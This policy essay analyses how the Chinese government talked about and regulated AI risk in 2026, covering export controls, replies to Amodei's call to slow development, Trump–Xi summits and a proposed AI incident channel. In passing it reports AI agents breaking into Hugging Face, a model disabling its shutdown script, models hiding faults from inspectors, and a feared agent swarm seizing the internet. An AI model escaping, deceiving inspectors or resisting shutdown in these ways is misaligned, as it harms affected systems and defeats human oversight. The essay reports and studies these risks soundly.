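The ministry's use of 失控, the term for loss of control, is also ambiguous. The spokesperson said that controls covering AI, biomedicine and solar technology would prevent "technology loss of control" (技术失控) and improper spread. Because the statement includes solar technology, the term there probably means the state losing track of who has a technology. Later, speaking only about AI, the spokesperson mentioned working with other countries to tackle its spread and loss of control. The usual meaning, AI escaping human control, fits better there.

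State media have been fairly open about the commercial motive. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gave "preventing the outflow of core technologies" as a reason for revising the export list. Companies must now register before control of a listed technology passes to a foreign owner. This rule covers cases like Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review.

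Some evidence points to concern about safety. The ministry justified the AI controls by citing the danger that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might attack critical systems, and it named keeping AI under human control as an aim. The computing threshold matches the one in the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety. But the dangers the ministry described all come from people using AI as a weapon, and the spokesperson gave no example of a model acting on its own.

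Chinese leaders may not separate commercial from security motives for restricting model weights. ChinaTalk quotes Xi telling a study session in 2020 that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". An official who thinks this way could want to restrict Kimi K3's weights both as a valuable secret and as a possible weapon.

The ban on malicious-code technology will matter most for safety, but its scope is unclear. It could cover only specialised hacking tools, or also general-purpose models that can write malicious code. Under the wider reading, a developer could not release such a model until it had removed that ability. The automatic licence would not help, because banned exports cannot be licensed. Officials would then also need a way to test what a model can do before its weights are public, and China's published rules do not yet require such testing.

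## How does Beijing respond when others ask it to slow down or admit the danger?

The commerce ministry's draft export list suggests that Beijing is willing to restrict AI when it writes the rules itself. When the head of an American company asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, Chinese newspapers and officials attacked his plan within two days. Yet the Chinese government has also acknowledged serious danger from AI in international statements, and Xi raised the danger with Trump two months after the dispute.

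### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

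By "pacing" Amodei did not mean a halt. Companies would go on training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
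2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

China would join at the third step, although Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order. Meanwhile he wanted Washington to hold China back, warning that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger for the United States and ...". *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) connects this warning with Beijing's quick reply. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and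 on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds a request to prevent "unauthorized distillation", or training a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

He had a smaller proposal for the two presidents' upcoming meeting in Washington. The blog post *Silly* (2026) quotes a report that he hoped they would agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. In the longer term he wanted the two countries to "put a speed limit on the rate of AI progress", but he expected military incentives to make that very difficult. Neither government is reported to have announced such a weapons ban after the summit.

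### The replies of 13 to 15 September

*Global Times* published an editorial on Sunday 13 September, the day after the essay. According to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026), the editorial called the essay a "rational statement" with a hidden agenda. It accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" China's AI to widen the gap before negotiating a slowdown with Beijing. As evidence, it cited the ban on chips and chipmaking equipment, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* quotes the editorial's English text, which calls the essay a "Cold War playbook" and a "silent AI Cold War".

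After Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, *China Daily* on Monday called the three men's position a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia reported.

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also replied on Monday, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. On Tuesday he answered another question about the American warnings, and this time he accepted much of their substance. ETV Bharat quotes him as saying that because AI was developing "at an incredible speed", countries had to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that "no single country or enterprise" could find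 effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role.

Tuesday's statement closely follows Xi's July speech in Shanghai, even listing fast progress, well-judged regulation and measures against loss of control in the same order. It therefore restated policy more than it reacted to new evidence. Guo did not dismiss the warnings, unlike President Trump, who had called concern about AI a "global warming scam" the day before.

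The timing made Beijing's position look odd from abroad. State Security Minister Chen Yixin's essay on the risks of AI had appeared that Sunday, and TC260 released version 3.0 of its safety framework on Monday. Rao (2026) put the warnings and the refusal in one headline, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. In the reported passages, the newspapers and Guo objected to who was proposing the slowdown and to the restrictions that came with it. Neither argued that AI should advance as fast as possible.

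### Which objections answer the essay

*Global Times* was right that Amodei wanted to hold back Chinese AI, but "hidden agenda" is a poor description because he said so publicly. He told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). Shultz, an American critic of the technology industry, also accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War, so a reader need not be a Chinese official to see the essay that way.

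The stronger claim, that the essay's real purpose was to contain China, doesn't fit the text well. Most of the plan would restrict American companies, and the only commitment that took effect immediately was Anthropic's. Someone who only wanted tighter chip controls could have asked for them without inviting evaluators into his company.

A slowdown confined to American companies would also help China, since Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. Trump objected to restrictions on AI partly for this reason. Amodei seems to have paired the slowdown with chip controls to meet that objection, and he promised time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The pairing may make a slowdown more acceptable in Washington, but it gives Beijing good reason to object, because China would stay behind for longer if everyone slowed down while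 it also lost access to chips.

*Global Times*' claim that containment comes first and negotiation later has some support outside its essay. In a paper on what AI leadership might look like in 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has defended its advantage in computing power. This is plausible because a government with a secure lead can slow down at less risk, and its rival has less hope of winning a race. But a government under pressure may treat every safety proposal as more pressure. Beijing has also responded to chip controls by spending heavily on its own chips, and if that succeeds, the American advantage will be temporary.

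*China Daily*'s complaint about the club is fair about the second step, in which companies in democratic countries would write the standards without China and China would be presented with them later. But its remark that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" is unfair to the plan's third and last step, which is global and includes authoritarian governments. Beijing also recruits for its own organisation after the rules are set. It proposed WAICO, hosted the signing of the founding agreement, and invited the United States in November, when the membership rules already existed.

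The word "coordinated" is harder to justify. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman said that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Companies can reach the same conclusion separately, especially after the same incident. They may also share a commercial interest, since rules that slow everyone tend to protect whoever is ahead, and Anthropic was preparing to go public.

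*Global Times* made one argument about safety itself, that excluding China would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control" worldwide. The editors used the word exclusion both for withholding what laboratories learn and for refusing to sell chips. Their argument is a good reason to share what laboratories learn. If American engineers discover how a model disabled its shutdown script and Chinese engineers don't hear of it, the Chinese laboratory may have to learn from its own accident. The argument is much weaker for selling chips, because a developer can use more computing power to build more capable models without learning how to control them.

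Guo could have meant either fear of AI or fear of China by "fearmongering". Fear of China is more likely, because he asked for safeguards against the dangers of AI the next day. The News International also presents Monday's statement as a reply to Amodei's demands for chip restrictions. However, the ministry may have softened its tone on Tuesday because Xi was about to visit Washington, and the record is too short to rule that out.

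Some Western readers blamed Amodei's language for the reaction. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being called "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He suggested starting from what both sides stand to lose, as in the Cold War arms talks that Amodei mentioned. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but found the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which abilities a Chinese lead would involve, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination.

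Politer wording would probably have changed the editorials more than the policy, because China's ministries have opposed chip controls for years, whatever reasons Washington has given for them.

The Chinese replies did not address the hardest questions, which were whether China would slow down if American companies did and whether it would let outside evaluators into a company such as Zhipu. The second question matters a great deal because neither side could trust a limit on the pace of AI development without some way to check compliance. *Silly* argues that a ban on AI-made weapons would be unenforceable for the same reason. Even in the 1950s, other countries could detect a nuclear test from far away, but a laboratory can train a model in secret.

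No government had asked Beijing to slow down. Amodei spoke for one company, and President Trump rejected the idea. Trump said on 13 September that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". If Chinese leaders had offered to slow down that week, they would have had no American counterpart to accept the offer.

China has also slowed its own companies before. In 2023 they delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its generative AI rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect that August. The delay applied to product releases, and the main concern was what the chatbots might output. But it shows that Beijing can hold back an entire industry when it thinks its rules are not ready.

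### What China signed before 2026

The Chinese government first endorsed a warning of catastrophe in November 2023, at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union joined the Bletchley Declaration, which says that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. The declaration lists "unintended issues of control" as one source of the danger. Its language is much closer to that of foreign safety researchers than the language of Xi's speeches is, and it came three years before the *Qiushi* article on human survival.

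Signing required little of China, because the declaration commits governments to identify risks together and develop their own policies, and sets no limits on any model. Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science who represented China, told the summit that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size.

Chinese officials attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China did not sign the ministers' statement. In it, governments undertook to work on thresholds for severe risks and discussed the risk of a model evading human oversight. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. That declaration contains much less about catastrophe. China therefore signed the two broader texts but not the more specific one. Three cases are too few to prove a policy, and Beijing may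 have stayed out in Seoul for diplomatic reasons unrelated to thresholds.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for people to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave matching accounts of the agreement, which made it more useful than a speech by either leader. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) treats it as a precedent for agreement on other shared dangers, because the two countries agreed despite their continuing rivalry.

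The statement is a narrower precedent than it sounds. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI could influence that decision earlier, for example by misreading a radar signal and falsely warning a president of incoming missiles. Neither side promised inspections, and neither gave up anything it is known to have wanted, since no leader is eager to let a machine start a nuclear war. An agreement to limit the training of new models would be much harder to reach, because both governments want those models.

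### The 2026 summits in two versions

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the first two meetings produced agreements on trade and on better communication about AI risks. The public record of the May meeting contains little else about AI. By September, according to The Korea Times, US Treasury officials and Chinese economic planners were holding talks that covered financial stability and the misuse of AI by hostile groups. The talks did not yet cover loss of control, and the newspaper urged the two governments to add it.

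The two governments described the later meetings differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| AI incidents (September) | A channel for handling them | The same |
| Human control (November) | People must take part in military decisions; AI must not act alone in major operations | AI must always remain under human control |
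| Regulation (November) | Trump warned that it could hamper innovation | Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks |
| Chips (November) | The US Treasury secretary said that remote access had been "curtailed" | Not mentioned in the report of the meeting |

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and Axios reported the new "dialogue" under that name (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement of 26 September called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, a polite response that falls short of adopting it.

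Neither name is good evidence of how much either government fears AI. The American name sounds like the superintelligence that safety researchers warn about, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and Trump had dismissed the warnings about superintelligence days before the summit. "AI," the Chinese name, is the ordinary word in every Chinese policy document, and a government may avoid a term simply because a rival uses it. The difference could still cause practical trouble if the two sides disagreed over whether the talks cover existing chatbots and agents or only more powerful future systems.

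In Shenzhen, Xi sounded more willing than Trump to cooperate on AI safety. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), which relied on the state news agency Xinhua. Trump argued against regulating AI globally, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presented the two positions as opposites.

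The contrast is real but smaller than it looks. Xi's phrase about human control has been official language since 2023, and repeating it committed him to nothing new. He did not propose a treaty, limits on models, or inspections. Trump had already agreed to an incident channel and to continue the talks. Still, Xi described AI risk as a task for China and the United States in particular, whereas in July he had addressed all countries and used part of the same passage to attack American restrictions.

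According to The Straits Times, the Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chip controls. At the first US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials had complained about American restrictions. This time Xi, or the report's drafters, apparently chose to keep AI and the restrictions apart. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told the newspaper that the omission was unsurprising because Beijing wanted to stress the general direction of relations.

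The most specific commitment from Shenzhen appears only in the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him describing the agreement in two ways, saying that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

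These rules differ because a drone that picks its own target makes a military decision, but few generals would call one drone strike a major military action. The wider version would restrict weapons that both armies are developing, while the narrower one would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to large conventional operations. Global Times' account of the meeting mentions neither. China has long said that it opposes machines that kill on their own, so Xi may well have agreed to something of this kind. Which version he accepted will remain unclear until the two governments publish the same wording, as they did on nuclear weapons.

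### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules to restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. American export controls already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but a company could still rent time on them in a data centre in South-East Asia, for example, and train a model there. The new rules are meant to close that gap. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and on 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

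In September, Amodei had asked Washington to stop remote access, among other things. The administration had its own reasons for acting, and there is no evidence that his essay influenced it. But from Beijing, the result looks much like what *Global Times* had predicted. Within ten weeks of the essay, Washington had adopted one of its proposed measures against China and had set no limit on how fast American companies could advance. That would have made it easier in late November than in September for a Chinese official to defend the belief that calls for caution serve to restrict China.

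Bessent gave a further reason for suspicion when he said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were using in cyberattacks. Chen Yixin had said something similar about American models two months earlier. Each government is thus more willing to point out the danger in the other's AI than in its own, and can use that danger as a reason to speed up.

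Beijing's complaint about chips goes beyond being unable to buy them. Trump has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under licence, but Beijing has avoided it to build up its own industry. Bessent confirmed that there had been few orders. Chinese leaders seem to want to stop Washington from deciding what China may have, even when Washington allows the sale.

Beijing also has leverage over Washington. China controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, metals used in missiles and drones, and in a 2025 truce it guaranteed deliveries in return for lower tariffs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Bloomberg in the report NDTV published that Washington had to "tread carefully" for this reason, and that the American AI boom depends on Chinese parts for data centres. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, so a dispute over remote access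 could become a trade dispute.

### Has the incident channel started to work?

The September agreement on AI incidents is the most practical one the two presidents have made about AI. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco and attacked computers in the other country, officials there might mistake it for a deliberate attack by a foreign state. A quick message could prevent a dangerous response. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, which would help for the same reason.

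Progress since then has been slow. In September the governments said they had agreed to establish a channel. By the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times reported only that they had agreed "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other of serious risks and incidents, and that its scope and operation were unclear. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy told the newspaper that success depended on turning the leaders' agreements into "working arrangements", so that presidents don't have to intervene in every dispute.

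Officials would have to decide what counts as a serious accident, who reports it and how soon, and whether to report accidents that stay inside a laboratory. Those accidents are the most embarrassing, and an honest report could give the other side commercial secrets or another argument for restrictions.

China's reporting rules probably don't cover accidents that a company contains during testing, so Chinese officials may have nothing to pass on to Washington. If Beijing wants the channel to cover loss of control, it will probably need a domestic reporting rule first.

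As of early December, Trump and Xi had last met in Shenzhen and were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected the main unresolved issues there to be tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, and did not list the incident channel.

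## Does fear of stigmatising AI limit what officials say?

In September 2026 Chinese newspapers treated Dario Amodei's call for caution as a way of holding China back. The stigmatisation claim is that the same suspicion also keeps Chinese officials from saying more about catastrophe, because they expect such talk to discredit AI. The claim has a foreign form and a domestic one.

Officials who avoid stigmatising AI may be worried about the reaction in Washington or at home. If a Chinese minister said that AI might kill everyone, American politicians could quote him to justify withholding chips. At home, alarm could put off the factory managers, investors and local governments on whom AI Plus depends. The first worry should make officials most guarded in front of foreigners, and the second in front of Chinese audiences. It is better to test the two explanations separately, because together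 they could explain silence in front of any audience.

### Has any official said so?

Searches of official and scholarly Chinese texts found no official who says that he avoids talk of catastrophe because it would stigmatise AI. The search terms were 污名化 (*wuminghua*, "stigmatise"), the stronger 妖魔化 (*yaomohua*, "demonise") and AI威胁论 ("AI threat theory"), which echoes the phrase Chinese officials use to dismiss foreign fears of China's rise. Outsiders infer this motive from how officials behave. The lack of such a statement is only weak evidence against the inference, because search engines cover Chinese official publications patchily and an official with this worry would have little reason to announce it.

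Officials do use 污名化 ("stigmatise") about AI, but in response to accusations of theft rather than warnings of catastrophe. On 27 July 2026 a reporter asked China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) about American threats to punish Chinese companies for "distilling" American models. The ministry accused Washington of "stigmatizing Chinese companies on all manner of groundless pretexts" and then imposing sanctions on them. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. Although this dispute was about theft, the ministry plainly thinks that sanctions follow a bad label, and the claim that fear of stigmatising AI limits what officials say depends on their thinking that way.

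Chinese scholars use the terms "threat theory" (威胁论) and "doomsday theory" (末日论) fairly neutrally. *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点*, published in the science journal 科技导报 in 2017, used 威胁论 for the old idea that AI will take people's jobs, and presented it as one side of a long argument. In the same journal, Chen Yun's *AI 时代的数智治理* (2025) treats 末日论 and technological utopia as two extremes to get past. Neither article suggests that gloomy talk about AI harms China.

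Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) come closer to a complaint about stigma in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, which rejects the popular comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. They think the comparison hides real differences in what the two technologies are and how they do harm, and that it makes people see AI through the American-Soviet Cold War and forget every other country. But they object to the comparison because it is inaccurate, not because it gives AI a bad name, and they want a better framework so that countries can cooperate on AI safety.

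The closest statements of the domestic and foreign forms of this fear both come from scholars. Yang Jianlei's warning in a Party magazine that public panic could lead to "strategic misjudgement" is close to the domestic form. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University gave the foreign form in September 2026, in an AFP report published by Gulf News. He said China worries that others may use "security" as "a tool to restrict its technological development".

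Sun's remark deserves some weight because he works at the Tsinghua centre of which Fu Ying, the former vice-minister, is founding chair. But he was describing a worry about foreign governments, and did not say that it stops officials from speaking about AI's risks. It has not stopped him from discussing them. In the same report he said that China and the United States were gaining "a more realistic and shared understanding of these risks". Three months earlier, in an essay collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, he had put loss of control over advanced AI first among the technical risks the two countries share. He hoped they might come to see each other as "co-risk bearers".

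### What Beijing fears from Washington

Chinese officials and state newspapers often complained in 2026 that Americans were smearing China's AI industry. In April, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to "smears and defamation" after American accusations about laboratories' intellectual property, according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). In June, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of making up stories about the industry to block cooperation. A month later, Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) objected to Brian Mast, chair of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling the United States the "superhero" of global AI and China its "supervillain".

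These passages defend Chinese AI without objecting to people who say that AI in general is dangerous. The stigmatisation claim conflates criticism of Chinese AI with warnings about AI in general. A Chinese official could resent Mast's speech and still warn about loss of control. Xi gave such a warning in the same month.

Beijing does have some reason to fear that Americans will use concerns about AI safety against China. In March 2026 a Shenzhen TV reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about reports that the US Department of War wanted AI tools to search China's power grids for weaknesses (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). A person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had justified the plan as a response to "what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails".

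Fear of American accusations could, however, make Chinese officials talk more about safety rather than less. A government accused of lacking guardrails can best reply by showing that it has them and knows why it needs them.

American officials also rarely justify restrictions by the danger of runaway AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in summer 2026 that the "biggest risk" was China surpassing the United States, and that this outweighed worries about safety and jobs, Science and Technology Daily reported. President Trump dismissed those worries altogether. A Chinese admission that AI might end humanity would add little to an argument about which country leads in AI. Amodei is the main exception, because he asked for both chip controls and slower progress in the same essay.

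Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague, writes that "excessive securitisation of technology" deepens mistrust, and that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult if each government sees every advance as a gain for its rival. Fu Ying had made a similar complaint at the Paris summit in February 2025. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), she says some countries are trying to shut down platforms for working together. Both women want officials to discuss the dangers more, and blame American policy for making that harder. Their claim is milder than the stigmatisation claim, because they argue that rivalry hinders joint work on AI safety, not that it makes the subject embarrassing.

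### Fear of alarm at home

The domestic form has some direct support. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) suggests that officials who promote AI as an economic engine "may also be silencing" pessimists. As evidence, it reports that censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes after the accidents drew wide attention online, and that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who broke textile machines in the 1810s. China also has no independent trade unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West.

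The removal of the crash posts may not show a fear of stigmatising AI, because Chinese censors often remove posts about embarrassing accidents of any kind. It would be stronger evidence if censors treated AI accidents more strictly than, say, mining accidents, but the newspaper does not make that comparison. The treatment of the taxi drivers is better evidence, since calling someone a Luddite is an attempt to make their fear look foolish.

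Other writing on jobs has a similar purpose but gentler wording. A column on the finance site of *Global Times* (Huanqiu, 2026) says that a widely read report about a "global intelligence crisis" in 2028 gives a useful warning but magnifies present anxiety and ignores how well markets, people and governments adapt. The columnist then lists Beijing's job measures and calls them reassuring. Li and Liu (2026), in *On the Technophobia Triggered by Artificial Intelligence in Modern Productive Labor*, treat workers' fear as a "technophobia" to resolve, but they trace it to real changes in social relations rather than to psychology alone.

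But Beijing tolerates claims that AI is oversold, which should hurt investment more than talk of extinction does. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes members of China's policy elite, among them the Peking University professor Mei Hong, who criticised the hype around large language models in 2025. Some doubted that AI would deliver the technological progress its backers expected. The same year, officials warned provinces against "disorderly competition and blind expansion" in AI Plus. Hearing that chatbots are oversold gives investors a reason to hold back, whereas hearing that AI may become too powerful might even lead them to invest more. If the government mainly wanted to protect enthusiasm for AI, it would silence the sceptics first.

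The Chinese public also seems hard to frighten. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries reported by the New York Times, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 percent of Americans. In newer figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI does more good than harm, against less than 45 percent of Americans. Officials can give such an optimistic public a few warnings without much risk of stigmatising AI, but the public may be optimistic partly because censors remove bad news. *China's Last Bus* adds that optimism and fear can look the same from the outside among people who remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s, because someone afraid of being left behind will also rush to learn the new tools.

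Public trust in the government might also make officials cautious at home. The New York Times reports that some Chinese parents let their children use AI toys because they trust the government to keep the models harmless. A leader who says that AI may escape human control is admitting that it may escape the government's control as well. That would be a reason to say less even if no investors or foreign rivals were listening.

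### American doom warnings in the Chinese press

State media have not consistently kept foreign warnings of extinction out of the newspapers, or published them only to mock them, as they would if officials feared alarm at home. *Taming AI to the benefit of humans* (2023), a commentary from Beijing carried by Asia News Network, asked whether AI would be a benevolent angel or a demon ready to "annihilate humanity", and passed on the fears of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. It appeared in May 2023, well before any Chinese model was near the frontier.

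The *Global Times* report of September 2026 on three worried Anthropic researchers is the clearest case. According to Cowhig's translation, the headline put "doomsday warning" in quotation marks, but the report was sober. It relayed that the researchers saw no imminent threat of the highest kind, but that AI was advancing far faster than expected and might be speeding towards a stage where people could not control it. Within days the same newspaper attacked Amodei's essay. The editors therefore seem to have had no objection to an American saying that AI could destroy humanity, but they objected when an American proposed to slow AI down while denying China chips.

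*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published in AI Frontiers, draws on more than 60 mainland Chinese media pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI, including *AI 2027*, a forecast of how superintelligence might arrive, and Amodei's *Adolescence of Technology*. The Chinese summaries were mostly urgent and credible, but they often left out sensitive subjects such as US-China competition and the Party's control.

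Editors kept the passages on danger and cut those on geopolitics, including the ones on beating China. This is hard to reconcile with either form of the claim. Editors who wanted to calm the public would have done the opposite, and editors who wanted readers to see AI safety as a plot against China would have quoted the passages on beating China. The study covers online media, where rules are looser than in the main Party newspapers, so it is better evidence of what censors permit than of what leaders think.

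State outlets also publish mockery of people who warn of AI catastrophe. In January 2026 the Asian edition of *China Daily* ran an opinion column titled *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'* (Edesess, 2026). Less than six weeks later, *China Daily* ran Zeng Yi's plea to slow work on superintelligence. Both pieces had a foreign or scientific byline, which lets a newspaper publish an argument without endorsing it.

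Scholars have at least as much room as officials to discuss catastrophic risk. *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Yao Xu and Zhang Ao, 2024) discusses human extinction as the possible outcome of AI's existential risks and traces most present ones to AI with the wrong goals. It recommends the official remedy of coordinating development and security. In July 2026 Fudan University released *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, 2026), a report on ethics in the "age of superintelligence", at the same state conference where Xi spoke. A forum on this subject at a government showcase suggests that the government does not regard it as taboo.

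### Four other explanations

Chinese officials do talk less about extinction than some American executives do, so something needs explaining. Four other accounts don't depend on stigma.

Some engineers and Huawei's Eric Xu reason that the danger looks like America's because China trails the United States in AI. If officials agree, we would expect their warnings to use American examples and to sharpen once Chinese models misbehave. The weakness of this explanation is that the gap is small. *Balancing capability and responsibility* (2026), an article in Beijing Review, a state weekly for foreign readers, says that industry insiders estimate the gap at about six months and that AGI is still "an unknown distance away". A six-month gap can justify staying calm for only about six months longer than the Americans. Anyone who expects the danger to be further off than that must think it is also far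 off for the Americans, which is a separate belief from thinking that China is behind.

The Party also ranks its own security above other kinds. Sheehan and Singer noted its "unwavering focus" on AI output, even in version 2.0 of the framework, which has a good deal about weapons and loss of control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an Asia Society finding that control of information comes first in Beijing's unwritten ranking of risks, and notes that catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents. On this account, officials are mostly occupied with threats to the Party's security rather than hiding a fear of extinction, so catastrophe should appear late in their lists of risks and seldom in binding rules.

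Brian Tse of Concordia AI thinks officials sincerely see AI as governable. He told AFP that Beijing treats it as a general-purpose technology, "something closer to electricity or the automobile" and "not a 'god-in-a-box'". He described it as hugely useful and "ultimately manageable through regulation". Governments responded to the dangers of electricity with fuses, wiring codes and inspectors, and kept building power stations. An official who thinks of AI this way would discuss loss of control calmly, as one hazard for engineers and regulators to handle, and would find a call to slow down pointless or suspicious.

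The comparison is limited because a power station doesn't hide its faults from inspectors, while TC260 itself has written that some models do. Tse said that sudden gains in ability, incidents that acted as "warning shots" and the automation of AI development had all made the subject a higher priority for Beijing.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group argues that Chinese officials have become more candid about AI safety as the country's models have improved. In DigiChina's collection she recalled that when Chinese models lagged, safety came at the bottom of leaders' speeches or got a "dutiful nod". She thinks the change also has a diplomatic motive, because a country that wants to lead on AI must show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns, especially in markets where it hopes people will adopt its models. She left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

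The stigmatisation claim holds that talk of danger reduces China's influence abroad, while Lu's second point is that it gains China some. Both could be true, since an American senator and an Indonesian minister may react differently to the same speech. Indonesia is a member of WAICO and the United States is not, which suggests that in Shanghai Beijing was mostly addressing people like the minister.

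### The predictions against the record

Each explanation leads to different expectations about who would warn, when, and in what words. The last column gives the record up to early December 2026.

| Explanation | Who warns, and to whom | When | In what words | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma abroad | Officials speak more freely in Chinese than to foreigners | Less often as Washington tightens its controls | They place the danger abroad and attach complaints about restrictions | The words fit. The timing does not, since warnings grew sharper as controls tightened |
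| Stigma at home | Officials warn foreigners, and the Chinese press keeps quiet | Less often while the economy is weak | They reassure people and belittle pessimists | Fits jobs and car crashes. The press carried extinction warnings anyway |
| China trails | Scientists warn, engineers and executives stay calm | More once Chinese models misbehave | They use American examples | Fits the engineers and the examples. Official warnings began in 2023, when the gap was wider |
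| Political security first | Security officials and the CAC warn other officials | When AI threatens control of information | They put the regime first and catastrophe late or nowhere | Fits Chen Yixin's essay and the binding rules. Does not explain the *Qiushi* sentence on survival |
| AI is governable | Regulators warn in the same way at home and abroad | After incidents | They talk of standards, monitoring and emergency plans, and never of a pause | Fits most official texts. Does not explain the attacks on foreign motives |
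| Candour follows capability | Senior leaders warn, often before foreigners | As Chinese models near the frontier, from 2025 | They borrow the terms of foreign safety researchers | Fits 2025 and 2026. Misses the UN speech, Bletchley and the 2024 framework |

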